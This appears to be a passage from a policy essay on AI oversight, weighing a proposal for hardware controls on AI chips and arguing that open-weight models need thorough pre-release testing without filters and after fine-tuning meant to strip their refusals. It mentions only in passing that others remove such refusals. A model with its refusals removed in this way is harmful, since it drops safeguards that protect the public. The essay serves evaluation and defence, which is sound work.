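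Gomes proposes controlling the chips, because nobody can copy a physical object over a network. New chips could keep signed records of large jobs and run the most capable models only in approved installations. He accepts that older chips would keep working for years without these controls, but argues that coverage would grow as owners replaced them. This seems plausible for the largest models, which need a data centre, but it would not help with smaller ones, which people already run on home computers.

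For an open-weight model, nearly all the checking has to happen before release. Inspectors should test it without filters and after trying to remove its refusals by fine-tuning, since strangers will do both within days. They should also give the model the best tools available. A developer that plans to keep its weights private can rely partly on filters and later checks, so it could reasonably face a lighter test before each update, provided its security makes theft unlikely.

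Later tests of an open-weight model still have some value. If one shows that the model can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, software companies can fix the weaknesses such attacks exploit, and governments can watch for the attacks. Inspectors can also refuse to clear the developer's next model until they understand why their first test missed the danger.
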